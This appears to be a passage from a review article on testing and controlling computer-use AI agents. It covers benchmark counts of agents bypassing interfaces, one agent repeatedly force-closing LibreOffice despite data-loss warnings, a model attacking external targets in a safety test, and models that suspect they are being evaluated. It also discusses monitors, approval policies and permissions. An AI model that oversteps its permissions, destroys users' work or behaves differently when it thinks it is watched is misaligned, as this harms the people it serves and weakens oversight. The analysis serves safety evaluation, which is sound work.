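| Bypassed the visible interface | 27 | 45 |
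| – changed system settings or software | 6 | 35 |
| – forced a program to close | 11 | 12 |
| – reused a login session to act outside the interface | 7 | 5 |
| – called a hidden API | 6 | 3 |
| – changed a program's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |

Opus used the screen far more than GPT-5.5 did but also bypassed the visible interface more often, so using the screen often evidently doesn't stop an agent from going around it.

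*OSWorld 2.0* is too sweeping in calling all of this unsafe. A programmer who reads a page's hidden data to save time has usually done nothing wrong, and people force frozen programs to close every day. But one agent killed LibreOffice repeatedly and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, which on a real computer could destroy somebody's work. *OSWorld 2.0* also makes the more general complaint, which is fair, that a careful assistant who was stuck would have stopped to ask.

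These agents had a whole Linux computer to work with. An agent working over a remote desktop would have no page data to read and perhaps no way to change system settings, so it would have fewer ways to overstep or to finish the task. If it didn't overstep, that could again be due to lack of opportunity.

### When the agent suspects a test

Recent frontier models often consider that they may be in a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found this in the written reasoning of 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on the model's reasoning effort.

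An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects a grade, or take less care because it thinks nothing around it is real. AISI could not tell how far this suspicion explained Astra's attacks on outside targets. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. However, AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped. The owner of a real system therefore can't rely on an agent to recognise that the system is real.

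Astra sometimes detected inaccuracies in AISI's simulation, so one remedy is to remove them. A convincing simulated accounting system would contain years of untidy records, including duplicate suppliers and unfinished invoices. It would also have logins that expire during the workday and colleagues who reply late. *OSWorld 2.0* partly achieves this realism by making names, dates and amounts agree across a user's email, bank and files.

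Live tests are the most realistic, but testers can't repeat them exactly. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 websites and services because real ones change their layouts, block automated visitors and can't be reset. Even so, scores are comparable only within a single release. The copies also leave out the people a mistake would affect. Zhu and Cai conclude that success on a copy of a website should not be taken as evidence that an agent will operate safely on live accounts.

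OpenAI simulated past coding tasks by keeping each real conversation fixed up to a certain point and having the new model write the next turn, while another model imitated the replies from its tools. When a judge saw the original and simulated versions side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's purpose-built scenarios.

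In 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Astra's lead was about as large on tasks where neither model said it suspected a test, so the lead probably doesn't come from efforts to impress the testers, unless the models made those efforts without saying so.

Failures this rare show why repeatability matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates *p₁* and *p₂* at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

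*n* ≈ 7.84 · [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

attempts per model. For 0.063% and 0.135%, that is about 30,000. No company would allow 30,000 trial runs on its live accounts, and if it did, the accounts would have changed long before the last one. Replaying screen work on that scale would be harder than replaying code, because the simulator would have to draw a believable new screen after every click.

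### Permissions and logs

Since tests will miss some failures, owners also need to limit what agents do and check it afterwards. Both are much easier with an API. A log entry such as `update_supplier(id=4471, street="9 Quay Road")` records what the agent tried to change. The entry for the same step on a screen might be `click(1220, 656)`, and the same click could save a record in one window and delete it in another. To interpret the entry, an auditor needs the screenshot from that moment, and sometimes facts the screen didn't show.

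An API's owner can set separate permissions for each function, as Peng wants, and a rate limit on each, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Such rules give some protection even when a model behaves badly. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls by rule, the six models attempted them just as often as before, but all of them leaked less private information.

No comparable rule can forbid a click at (1220, 656). An agent on a screen usually has all the rights of the person or computer it works through, which *TClone* (2026) calls "ambient authority". On a typical desktop, these include access to saved logins, private files and internal company services. *TClone* found that a machine set up for OSWorld tasks exposed over 100,000 files, of which both people and agents used only a tiny fraction. An owner can block access to much of what goes unused without hindering the work, but cannot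 as easily allow one button and block another in the same window.

Developers partly make up for this by having the agent ask the user first, or by having another model check its actions. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a policy that told the agent when to get the user's approval cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. On the company's benchmark of tempting screen tasks, a reviewing model reduced Sol's harmful outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%. Both measures helped the worse-behaved model most, but neither guarantees that the agent won't take an action, as blocking the function call would.

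A good argument for having agents use screens is that people can watch what happens. Zhang and colleagues observe that a user can follow each click and step in, whereas API calls are usually not visible to the user. A clerk might notice the agent opening the wrong supplier's record before it reaches Save, but the equivalent API call would already have finished. A function's name can also give little indication of what it does. The agent that exposed a secret key on GitLab did so through an ordinary upload, which would have looked harmless in a log of its commands. Zhu and Cai add that a series of individually permitted calls can produce a result that nobody would have approved.

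This visibility helps only if somebody is watching. Few people will watch a 40-minute task to the end, and when an agent sends several clicks at once, nobody has time to object between them. Zhu and Cai also warn that people get used to approving requests and stop reading them. Reviewing a recording of the screen later would catch more, but a payment may already have gone out by then.

Many agents will have both kinds of interface, and Zhu and Cai argue that the same policy must then cover both. Otherwise, an agent whose API key doesn't allow it to edit bank details could change them by opening the old accounting program under a clerk's login.
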